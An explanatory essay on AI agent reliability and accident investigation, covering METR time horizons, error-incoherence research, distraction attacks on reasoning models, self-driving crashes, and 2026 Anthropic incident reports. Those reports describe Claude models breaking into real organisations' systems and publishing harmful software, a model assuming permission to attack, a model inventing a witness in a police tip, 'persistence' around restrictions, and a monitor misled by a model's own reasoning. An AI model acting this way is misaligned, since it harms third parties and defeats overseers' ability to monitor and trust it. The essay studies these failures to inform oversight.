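ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules the player has to work out. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve every game and the leading models scored under 1%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a test setup adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

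METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks the time horizon of AI agents, which is the length of the tasks they can complete. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025 and is now up to 27 hours for the best public models.

### Success half the time

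An agent with a time horizon of 27 hours, as usually defined, should fail about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 27 hours, so the figure doesn't mean that it can be trusted with a job that long. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, testers estimate how long each task takes a skilled person, usually by paying people to do it. They then fit a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the length of the task. The time horizon is usually reported as the length at which this chance is 50%.

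The curve has roughly this form, where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon, and *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a time horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. Those two points give a *k* of about 0.8. If the same curve held for shorter tasks, GPT-5 would reach 99% success only on tasks that take a person about half a minute.

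METR does not publish a 99% figure. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. The half-minute estimate also comes from a curve that is unreliable for short tasks, because it assumes that difficulty rises steadily with length. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI.

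METR expects time horizons at higher success rates to grow about as fast as those at lower rates, because the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. This supports the second view, though the horizons at higher success rates start much lower. If the ratio between GPT-5's 50% and 80% horizons also held for a model with a 50% horizon of 27 hours, that model would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about five hours.

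The growth in time horizons is better established than their exact lengths. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because METR's tests then contained few tasks long enough to challenge the model. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), ErnestScribbler allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short.

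### Messier work

METR's tasks are well specified, and a computer can check most of the answers, but real jobs are often less tidy. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how coding agents perform in the company's own research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a finished model).

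Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses the OpenAI data to argue that popular forecasts greatly overstate what agents can do. For September 2026, Naam compares an extrapolated time horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success with OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes, which is 133 times shorter. The ratio makes METR's tests look worse than they are, because the 26.7 hours was extrapolated from a different index, and METR's own 27-hour figure is for 50% success. Some of OpenAI's tasks may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection Naam discusses. Even allowing for these problems, 12 minutes is short for an agent that can finish nearly half of jobs lasting two to four hours.

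Agents also do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Companies can train a model intensively on coding and mathematics because a computer can mark the answers. Judgment about matters such as whether it is wise to delete a storage volume may improve more slowly, because no computer can mark it reliably.

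None of these figures measures how often disastrous errors happen, because an agent that leaves a program unfinished and one that wipes a company's database each count as one failed task.

### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that don't

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of a model's error repeats from run to run. They ran each model at least 30 times on every question and split its error into two parts:

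error = bias² + variance

The bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and the variance is how much its answers differ from run to run. In these terms, error-incoherence is

error-incoherence = variance ÷ error

It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistakes and 1 if its errors are purely inconsistent.

Suppose a question has a right answer, written as (1, 0), and one tempting wrong answer, written as (0, 1). The Brier score, one of three error measures that Hägele and colleagues tried, adds up the squared differences from the right answer. A wrong run therefore scores 1² + 1² = 2, and a right run scores 0.

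If the model is right in half of its runs, its total error is 0.5 × 2 = 1.0. Its average answer is (0.5, 0.5), so its squared bias is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. The other 0.5 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.5 / 1.0 = 0.5. If the model improves until it is right in 90% of its runs, the total error falls to 0.2. The average answer is now (0.9, 0.1), so the squared bias is 0.02. The remaining 0.18 is variance, and the error-incoherence rises to 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9.

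| Runs with the right answer | Total error | Squared bias | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 99% | 0.02 | 0.0002 | 0.0198 | 0.99 |

As the model improves, it makes fewer errors of both kinds, but consistent errors decline faster. When there is only one possible wrong answer, error-incoherence always equals the model's probability of being right. High error-incoherence therefore doesn't mean that a model is erratic in the everyday sense.

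Hägele and colleagues score a whole test by adding up the variance and the error over all the questions, then dividing the total variance by the total error. Two models that are both right 99% of the time on 100 questions can get almost opposite scores. A model that always gets the same question wrong and the rest right has an error-incoherence of 0, while a model that gets every question wrong in 1% of its runs has an error-incoherence of 0.99.

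A tester who asks each question once is certain to see the first model's mistake, but has a 37% chance of seeing no mistake from the second.

### What the repeated runs found

The study tested three commercial models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini) and Qwen3 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The models answered multiple-choice questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and MMLU, a test of general knowledge. They also fixed bugs in real software and answered questions such as whether they would resist being changed.

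The clearest result was that errors became less consistent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also split the runs on each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but the errors in the longer half were much less consistent. When agents repaired software, runs with more actions showed the same pattern.

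Model size had mixed effects. On MMLU, larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest ones, though Hägele and colleagues call the second trend noisy. They also trained small networks to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. In larger networks, bias fell faster than variance, which means that aiming for the right point improved more than moving towards it steadily.

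Faulty answer keys may explain part of the result for easy questions. In 2024, Gema and colleagues estimated that about 6.5% of MMLU questions contain errors. If the official answer is wrong, a good model will consistently answer correctly and be marked wrong, which will count as bias. As a model improves, its real mistakes on easy questions disappear but the faulty questions remain, so its errors will seem to become more consistent.

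The researchers collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As the theory predicts, the variance was inversely proportional to group size, while the bias stayed the same. The researchers warn that this remedy is often impractical for agents, which usually can't undo an action and try it again. An agent could still vote on a command before running it, but checking every command this way would be slow and expensive.

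METR's data suggest that many failures repeat on the same tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it solved the mixed tasks half the time, about two-thirds of its failures were on tasks it never solved. This doesn't contradict *The Hot Mess of AI*, because an agent can fail the same task in a different way each time. Succeeding on every run also doesn't prove high reliability, because METR normally runs each task only six times, and an agent with a 90% chance of success on each run would pass all six about 53% of the time.

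### Does inconsistency make disasters less likely?

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like steadily pursuing a wrong goal. In their summary, they imagine an AI that is trying to run a nuclear plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. Disastrous errors of this kind might persist as models improve, but the experiments don't show how often they would happen.

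In the best-known criticism, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM (2026) objects that the everyday meaning of "incoherent" makes the results sound more important than they are. By the paper's measure, a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent even though it hardly ever makes a mistake, while a broken model that gives the same answer to everything counts as perfectly coherent. RobertM also notes that larger models' errors were more consistent in four of the five groups of MMLU questions, and that the rise in incoherence in the hardest group was slight. Another objection is that a small network may miss its target because it lacks ability, so a miss is not evidence that it has the wrong goal.

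One of the researchers replied that the term had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated what the results mean for advanced AI. The senior author, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, apologised for the hastily written blog post and revised it, but defended the paper. He argued that the measure describes what a model's errors are like, not how many it makes. Companies work hard to reduce the number of errors, but put little effort into changing the mix. He also conceded that the relation between intelligence and inconsistency is complex, and relied mainly on the result about longer tasks, which he called extremely robust.

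*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the questions may explain that result. A short chain of reasoning might make only one or two of the possible answers seem plausible, while a long chain could lead to any of them. Longer runs would then produce more varied errors with any model. This is a fair objection to the claim that long reasoning causes inconsistency, but users should expect more varied errors from long runs either way.

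The exchange doesn't settle whether disastrous errors fade as language models improve. A model can become safer while its error-incoherence rises, as in the worked example. But if more of the remaining errors are random slips, they will be harder to find in advance and to reproduce afterwards, because the model may get the same case right when an investigator runs it again.

### Reliability on simple questions

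A more direct approach is to ask capable models easy questions and count the failures. Faulty answer keys can distort this count too, because a model that scores 98% on an easy test may have made no real mistakes. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Joshua Vendrow and colleagues (2025) therefore checked questions from 15 popular tests and corrected or removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers. The leading models of the time still failed some primary-school arithmetic problems.

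Some of these failures followed a pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, sometimes correctly calculated that a school trip needed a whole number of buses, then added another on the grounds that nobody can hire part of a bus. A pupil who had divided correctly would be unlikely to do that. The models in the study are now very old, and these faults may well be gone. The cleaned questions are still useful because a failure on one of them is much more likely to be a real error.

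In a newer example, which spread widely in February 2026, someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and must decide whether to walk or drive. They should drive, because the car has to be there. The AI company Opper put the question to 53 models in its *Car Wash Test* (2026), and 42 recommended walking. When Opper asked each model ten times, only five were right every time. In a comparison survey of 10,000 people, about 28% also chose to walk.

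Companies have released several generations of models since then. The question is so well known that it is probably in the training data of newer models. A correct answer from them is therefore weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar question of the same kind.

The broadest measurements come from *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by Stephan Rabanser, Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton University. They argue that a single success rate leaves out most of what matters about an agent. They measure whether an agent behaves the same way each time, copes with small changes such as reworded instructions, can predict when it will fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. They tested 14 models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in ability had brought only small gains in reliability.

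The Princeton study and METR measure different things, so the study's results are compatible with METR's finding that time horizons at 50% and 80% success have grown at similar rates. An agent that learns to do longer tasks will improve on both of METR's figures, even if it is no better at recognising when it is about to fail. The Princeton study came out in February 2026, so it doesn't cover the models behind the large gains later that year. It is good evidence that reliability can lag behind ability, but not good evidence that it still lags in newer models.

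### Irrelevant text and longer thinking

Some reasoning models can get mathematics problems wrong when the problem includes an irrelevant sentence that a person would ignore. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Meghana Rajeev and colleagues (2025) searched automatically for sentences that made a weaker model fail, then tried them on stronger models. Adding the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives more than doubled the chance of a wrong answer. The same sentences worked on many different problems, so an attacker would not need to write a new one each time.

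More time to think does not always help with such distractions. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), Gema, Hägele and colleagues gave models simple questions padded with irrelevant details. In one, a person has an apple and an orange, with a 61% probability that the apple is a Red Delicious, and the model has to say how many fruits the person has. Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better, but tended to mistake a question for a familiar problem that it resembled.

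These tests used models from 2025, and the much stronger models of late 2026 may ignore both the cats and the apple variety. Even if they do, other distractions could still cause errors, especially ones that an attacker finds by searching.

More thinking time usually helps on ordinary questions. When Hägele and colleagues gave models a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and errors became slightly more consistent in every model except Claude Sonnet 4. They suggest the extra time lets a model go back and correct itself. But when a model happened to reason for longer than usual under the same budget, its errors became much less consistent and its accuracy hardly changed. A company could therefore allow plenty of thinking time and still have a person check unusually long runs.

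### Fewer errors, larger losses

Even if disastrous errors become rarer, the total harm can grow, because people give better agents more work and more access. A simple estimate multiplies three numbers:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of a disastrous error per action × average loss per error

Suppose a company's agents take 1,000 actions a day and one action in a million is disastrous. The company should expect a disaster about every 1,000 days. It then buys a model that is ten times safer and, because the model is so good, uses it for 100 times as many actions. It should now expect a disaster about every 100 days. If the new agents can also reach live customer records, while the old ones worked only on test data, each disaster will also do more damage.

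At the doubling time of 3.6 months in METR's figures, the time horizon of AI agents grows about tenfold in a year. If companies lengthen the tasks they give to agents at the same pace, the chance of a disastrous error per hour's worth of work has to fall about tenfold each year just to keep the risk per task constant. The rate of ordinary failures on METR's tests seems to have fallen about that fast. The tests don't show whether the rate of disastrous errors has too, because they don't distinguish those errors from other failures.

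Larger tasks do not necessarily cause larger losses. An agent that works longer has more chances to notice a mistake and repair it, provided the mistake can be undone. Barriers such as the 48-hour delay Railway introduced after the PocketOS deletion reduce the average loss without changing the model. But a company that removes such barriers because its new agent rarely fails could lose much of what it gained from the better model.

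Companies could measure the trend directly by recording every agent action that someone had to reverse or pay to fix, and what it cost. They could then compare successive models by the number of serious cases per million actions and the cost of each case. If a new model had half as many ordinary failures as the last one and just as many serious ones, it would score much better on a standard test, but these records would show that it was no safer.

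## What investigators of real accidents could establish

In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) propose a way to find out why an agent made a serious mistake, based on the methods that aviation investigators use for human error. They sort causes into three groups. System factors, such as an agent's training or standing instructions, are the same wherever people use the agent and make certain failures more likely. Contextual factors, such as an unclear request or a misleading web page, trigger a failure on a particular occasion. Cognitive errors are the resulting faults in how the agent takes in information, interprets it, decides or acts.

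These groups fit the three questions of a review fairly well. The logs show what happened, including many of the cognitive errors. The contextual factors are the trigger, and the system factors are the disposition. Real inquiries have usually established what happened and often what triggered it. The disposition has been hardest to identify when it came from something the system had learned.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

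On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if needed. The car was a prototype, not a highly accurate system, but few accidents of this kind have such a detailed public record. The *Vehicle Automation Report* from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, lists how the software labelled Herzberg and where it expected her to go.

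| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

The software never labelled Herzberg a pedestrian. Hand-coded rules explain much of what followed. Whenever the software changed an object's label, it stopped using the object's earlier positions to predict its path, so each change discarded the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. The software treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and usually expected vehicles and bicycles to keep to their lane. WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* quotes the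 NTSB's finding that the design did not consider jaywalkers.

Another rule explains the late braking. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact, but Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency manoeuvre, because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the pause, the car was designed to brake hard only if it could still avoid the crash, not merely to make the crash less severe, as Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* notes. With 0.2 seconds left, the car sounded an alarm and began to slow gently, and it hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

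The car was doing about 43 miles an hour when it identified the danger. If it had braked hard immediately, at 7 metres per second squared, instead of pausing, it would have hit her at less than 20 miles an hour. This rough calculation ignores the moment that brakes take to build up force.

Investigators could use the logs and the rules to explain why the car did not brake in time, given the labels. But a learned classifier produced those labels, and the NTSB's reports don't establish why it kept changing between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle". People seen from the side with a bicycle, at night and away from a crossing, may have been rare in its training data, but that is a guess, like the one about the missed hip fracture.

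Uber later ran the recorded sensor data through newer software. According to the company, the new version identified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the impact, early enough to brake. This is evidence that the new software could handle that scene, but it doesn't show what the old classifier had learned.

The NTSB put most of the blame on people. In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), it concluded that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. Police had concluded that she was watching *The Voice*. The NTSB also criticised Uber's safety culture. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the number of employees in each car from two to one, and it rarely checked its recordings of drivers.

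A camera could show where the driver was looking, but not why she felt safe looking away. To explain that, the NTSB relied on research into "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that nearly always works. Investigators therefore inferred the driver's disposition too, but they could draw on decades of studies of other people. They had no comparable studies of Uber's classifier.

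### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled towards the side of the road, dragging her underneath it for about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries. This is a much clearer disastrous error than the Waymo taxi's drive into floodwater, because any driver who had just hit someone would know to find out where that person was before moving off.

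In January 2024 Cruise published a review by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. Exponent traced the dragging to the taxi's software, which had failed to track the pedestrian accurately just before the impact and classified the collision as a hit to the side of the taxi instead of the front. The taxi then pulled out of traffic, as engineers had programmed it to do after a minor side collision. A camera on the left of the taxi showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs while the taxi was stopped, but did not identify them as part of a person.

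As in Tempe, a rule that people can read made the consequences of a perception error much worse. Cruise could therefore change the rule without fully explaining the error, and it recalled all 950 of its cars to do so. It remains harder to explain why software that had learned to recognise pedestrians failed to recognise a pair of legs.

In the recall notice, Cruise also estimated that, before the change, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven about five million miles without a driver. At those rates, the chance of at least one such collision over that distance was between 5% and 39%, so a clean record up to then would have been only weak evidence that the fault did not exist.

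Regulators had trouble learning even what had happened. A recording of the crash existed from the start, but Cruise controlled who saw it and how. Quinn Emanuel found that Cruise's staff played regulators the video but did not mention the dragging, which some of them may have missed because of a poor internet connection. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks after the crash.

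### Cars that rely on one network

In both cars, hand-written rules connected what the software recognised to what the car did. Some newer systems have far fewer such rules. According to Tesla's release notes, version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software replaced more than 300,000 lines of hand-written code for city driving with a single neural network trained on millions of video clips. Despite the software's name, a person must still supervise it.

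In October 2025, NHTSA opened an inquiry into about 2.9 million Teslas that could use this software. NHTSA had 58 reports of traffic violations, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. In six of the reports, a car drove through a red light and then crashed. Several cars had made the same mistake at one junction in Maryland, and NHTSA noted that Tesla had since acted to address the problem there.

The repetition suggests that something about the junction triggered the error, but it doesn't show what the network had learned that made it run the light. NHTSA's opening summary contains nothing like the table of labels from Tempe. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the summary opened an inquiry while the Tempe document came near the end of one, and Tesla's own records may contain much more.

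The system's design also affects what investigators can establish. A network that turns video directly into steering and braking does not need a separate step that labels a light as red and a rule to stop. Investigators could still look for the trigger by replaying altered video, but they could not find the equivalent of Uber's one-second pause by reading the code. Engineers can also train such a network to report what it detects, but they would then have to show that the report describes what controlled the car.

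### When Anthropic's models entered real systems

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, which seems to give investigators a statement of motive that no car can provide. Anthropic first relied on such statements in the summer of 2026, then changed its mind.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In July, Anthropic said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew this explanation and said it should not have made such strong claims based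 only on what the models had written.

The transcripts gave a good account of what happened. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on a public site, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model repeatedly wrote that the internet it was using was simulated. The investigators ran experiments on copies of the model to test whether this explained its behaviour.

They first showed separate copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident on its own, and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly treated incoming evidence that way in only about 1% of its actions. So it could recognise the signs, but hardly ever did so while pursuing the task.

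The investigators then altered the evidence in the transcript and reran the model from there. When they added stronger signs of a real system just before the model committed to its plan, it wrote that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from about 11%. It still went ahead in about 45% of reruns either way. If a sincere belief that it was in a simulation had allowed the model to act, weakening that belief should have made it act less often.

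The model's beliefs still had some effect, however. When the investigators added a line stating that the system was live on the public internet, the model never went ahead by its original route, although in 22% of the reruns it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Another experiment suggested that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue. A reminder to leave outside systems alone stopped it 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier.

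Questioning the model was less reliable. Its answers depended on how investigators phrased the question and who they said would read the answers. It acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when the question came as a private note, compared with 13% otherwise. Anthropic also examined the model's internal values, but considered the results only weak evidence.

The company concluded that the model's reasoning was biased and that it had acted recklessly. It did not settle whether the model had been sincere, and its researchers disagreed about what it means for a model to hold a belief. The evidence for bias is convincing because it comes from comparing the model's behaviour under different conditions and doesn't depend on the model's own account, but it is weaker evidence of anything like an intention to deceive.

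The same outcome had a different explanation in another model. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company, but assumed that it had permission to attack because the company's name matched that of the fictional target. It attacked the same company in four separate runs. When the investigators added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. The shared name is therefore a likely trigger, and the model's failure to check that it had permission is part of the disposition.

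Anthropic also looked for the origin of Mythos 5's bias in its training. It found no single cause, but one likely contributor was the lack of exercises that rewarded the model for accepting that a task was impossible. Anthropic had trained one version with these exercises and one without. It released the one without, partly because there was weak evidence that the exercises made the model lazy and partly because employees found that version more useful. It now calls leaving the exercises out a mistake.

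To test the effect of such exercises, researchers took a copy of the model from midway through training and trained it on a wider range of them. On a scale from 1 to 10, where higher means more biased reasoning, the new version averaged about 2.8 and the released Mythos 5 about 4.1. An inquiry into a human driver could never obtain this kind of evidence about a disposition, because no one can return the driver to an earlier stage of life and train them differently. But another model awarded the scores, and the scenarios were simulated. The test doesn't show that the exercises would have prevented the real incident.

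Anthropic was investigating its own products, and its first accounts contained errors. The day after it published the assessment, it corrected a statement that one model had entered several neighbouring systems. The model had tried to enter several but had entered only one. METR agreed to investigate independently for an initial eight weeks, with access to the transcripts and employees.

### A false tip found two months later

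The model's actions were much simpler in a case from Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October. On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On one of the pages, the Philadelphia police asked for information about an unsolved murder. The model filled in the form, writing that it remembered seeing "someone matching the description" nearby. The page contained no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

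The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to detectives. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its test logs on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police did not know about it until the company told them on 7 October, and they called the delay "unacceptable", according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). Without Anthropic's logs, the tip would probably have stayed in a spam folder.

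The trigger is fairly clear. The model's instructions prohibited purchases, personal data and anything destructive, but not submitting forms, and the model happened to reach a page where a form could do harm. It is much less clear why the model invented a witness. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the actions it disclosed to "persistence", meaning that a model works around a restriction instead of stopping. That explanation fits the tip poorly, because no restriction seems to have blocked the model. The model may have treated the page as an exercise, but nobody has shown this. Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations, a remedy that works whatever the reason was.

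### Why an error may not recur on replay

In one incident that Anthropic replayed, an unreleased research model had broken into an outside system, noticed the name of a real company and stopped. This looked like good judgment, but when the investigators reran the model from that moment, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5% of the reruns. In the others, it was still going when the rerun ended.

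The model might have stopped later. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in each further ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and a 94% chance within 500. But if the runs that continued at first were also the most likely to keep going, some might never have stopped. Anthropic says it does not know which is closer to the truth.

A disastrous error can be just as hard to reproduce as this good decision. A language model calculates a probability for each possible next token and then usually picks one at random, with more probable tokens picked more often. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of deciding to delete a database when given one exact input. An investigator who reruns that input 100 times has only about a 1% chance of seeing the deletion again, so 100 harmless reruns would not show that the log was wrong or that the fault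 had gone. If the mistake had low error-incoherence, the same result would suggest one or the other, because such a mistake should appear in nearly every rerun.

Disasters are harder to reproduce when the task is long. If a disaster required five unlucky choices, each with a 20% chance, a rerun from the beginning would repeat all five about once in 3,000 attempts. A rerun from just before the last choice would reproduce the disaster about once in five attempts, so investigators often restart a transcript in the middle. But the model then starts with the earlier bad choices in its context, which may make it more likely to continue in the same way.

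Turning off the random choice does not always make a model repeat its answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab set a model to always choose the most likely token, then gave it the same request 1,000 times. It produced 80 different answers because computers round the results of additions. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order depended on how many requests the server was processing at once. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, then diverged when a rounding difference changed which token ranked as most likely. When the researchers kept the order of the calculations the same, all 1,000 answers were identical.

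An investigator with the exact model and a full transcript can also run the recorded text through the model again to get the probability of each token it originally chose. If a command to delete a database had a 30% probability, it was not an unlikely choice at that point, even if it never appears in a handful of reruns. But that probability depends on everything before the command, including the model's own reasoning, so it doesn't show how likely the whole run was.

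### What an inquiry needs to keep

To replay an accident, investigators need a record of everything the model received, including its standing instructions, any documents it read and its earlier messages, as well as the user's request. They also need the exact version of the model, since an update can remove the fault or add another. The settings that controlled randomness must be recorded too, including the seed and how strongly the system favoured likely tokens. If small rounding differences affect the output, investigators also need the same software and similar hardware.

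For an agent, the record must also contain each tool call (a command it sent to another program) and the reply. In the PocketOS case, investigators could not have explained from the conversation log alone how one command could delete a live database. They also had to know what the agent's token allowed and how Railway handled deletions. Even a complete log contains replies only for the path the agent took, so if a rerun takes a different path, someone has to simulate the outside systems' replies. Anthropic used another Claude model for this, and acknowledges that the simulated replies may have made the reruns less realistic.

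Ezell and colleagues want companies to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the system's tools. They separate what belongs in every incident report from what a company should keep and hand over when an investigator asks. The distinction matters because a full log may contain a customer's private messages. Public incident databases depend on voluntary reports and published information, so they usually lack records such as an agent's written reasoning.

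Even with good records, investigators may be unable to explain why a model tends to behave as it does. Ezell and colleagues give the example of an April 2025 update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter its users. OpenAI had all the records, but could say only that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, might have combined to cause the problem.

Investigators also have to find the incident in the records. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four break-ins. Its later search covered about 481 million. A simple filter picked out 9.2 million of these for a Claude model to read, and the search found no other incidents as serious. Automated readers can also miss problems. One of Anthropic's existing monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the model's written claim that everything was simulated misled the monitor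 too. When the investigators removed the written reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act makes some of this a legal duty. Systems it classifies as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, must be able to record events automatically, and the companies that make and use them must keep the logs they control for at least six months. A maker must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The maker must then investigate, and must tell the authorities before changing the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes, because repairing a fault could destroy the best evidence of it.

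Most of this is not yet in effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027, or from 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules. Cars come mainly under separate vehicle laws, so the Act would add little to an inquiry into a crash like the one in Tempe.

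EU law already requires makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them without undue delay. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce it a year later. An accompanying voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, allows five days for a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach and calls for a root cause analysis that covers the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. Ezell and colleagues examined a draft of the code and objected that the EU had not explained how to carry out such an analysis.

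The six-month minimum for logs may also be too short for rare errors. Anthropic found Haiku's false tip after ten weeks, but the earliest of the four break-ins happened in January 2026 and Anthropic did not find it until August. A company that deleted its logs after six months would have lost its record of the break-in before anyone knew to investigate it.

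## Can an error be explained from inside the model?

Even a complete log of an accident records only the model's inputs and outputs. The tendency behind the error lies in the model's learned numbers, so finding it requires looking inside the model. Researchers in a field called interpretability have built several tools for this, some of which have passed much harder tests than others.

### What a good explanation lets people do

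An explanation can sound right and still be wrong. A faithful explanation, which names what actually produced a decision, should let people do three things that a merely plausible one wouldn't: switch the error on and off by adding or removing the supposed cause, predict new failures, and repair the model so that it gets those new cases right as well as the old one.

The hip network may have missed a displaced fracture because the broken bone formed a curve like Shenton's line, but this is only a guess until it is tested. If it is right, editing the X-ray to break up the curve should make the network detect the fracture. The network should also miss other displaced fractures that form the same curve, and extra training on some of these should help it detect the rest.

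Stopping an error by removing its suspected cause is weak evidence on its own, because almost any large change to a network will alter some of its answers. Researchers therefore need to compare the removal with a change of the same size elsewhere in the network. Suppose a model makes an error in 80% of reruns. If removing the suspected cause lowers this to 5% and an equally large random change lowers it only to 75%, the suspected cause clearly matters. If the random change lowers it to 10%, the experiment provides very little evidence about the cause.

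The explanation of KataGo's blunders does well on the first two counts, since closing a ring reproduces the blunder and new rings cause new blunders. It has been less useful for repairing the program, which remained vulnerable to other rings after training on known ones.

### Heat maps of influential pixels

The makers of the hip network used saliency maps, also called heat maps. Most saliency maps start from the same calculation. Let *S*(*x*) be the network's score for an answer, such as "fracture", for the image *x*. The simplest map shows the gradient, ∂*S*/∂*x*, which is how much the score would change, pixel by pixel, if that pixel alone became slightly brighter.

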